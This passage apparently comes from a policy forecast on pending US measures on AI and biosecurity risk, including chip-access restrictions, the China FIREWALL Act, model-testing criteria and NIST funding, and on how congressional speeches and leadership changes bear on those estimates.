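Several of these responses could happen soon. Lau and colleagues report that the leaders of both parties in the House support adding chip restrictions to the defence bill, and one proposal under discussion would permanently ban remote access from China to the most advanced chips. The bill on government devices, the China FIREWALL Act, went to a House committee in October, according to MeriTalk. If the Commerce Department set criteria for testing models before their parameters become widely available, it would be following a 2024 recommendation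 from its own agency, the NTIA. Funding for NIST is in doubt because the new screening policy makes its duties "subject to the availability of funding", according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*.

Speeches should change these probabilities very little. In November Senator Chris Van Hollen said Congress needed a "day-one plan" for AI risks and called bioweapons and cyberattacks a "very urgent matter", according to CBS News' *Sen. Van Hollen calls for legislative action*. He was running to lead the Senate Democrats and lost on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not said whether he supports the joint committee on AI that Van Hollen backed. Creating that committee with power to write bills would justify a small increase in the emergency-power and testing estimates, if Schumer does so.
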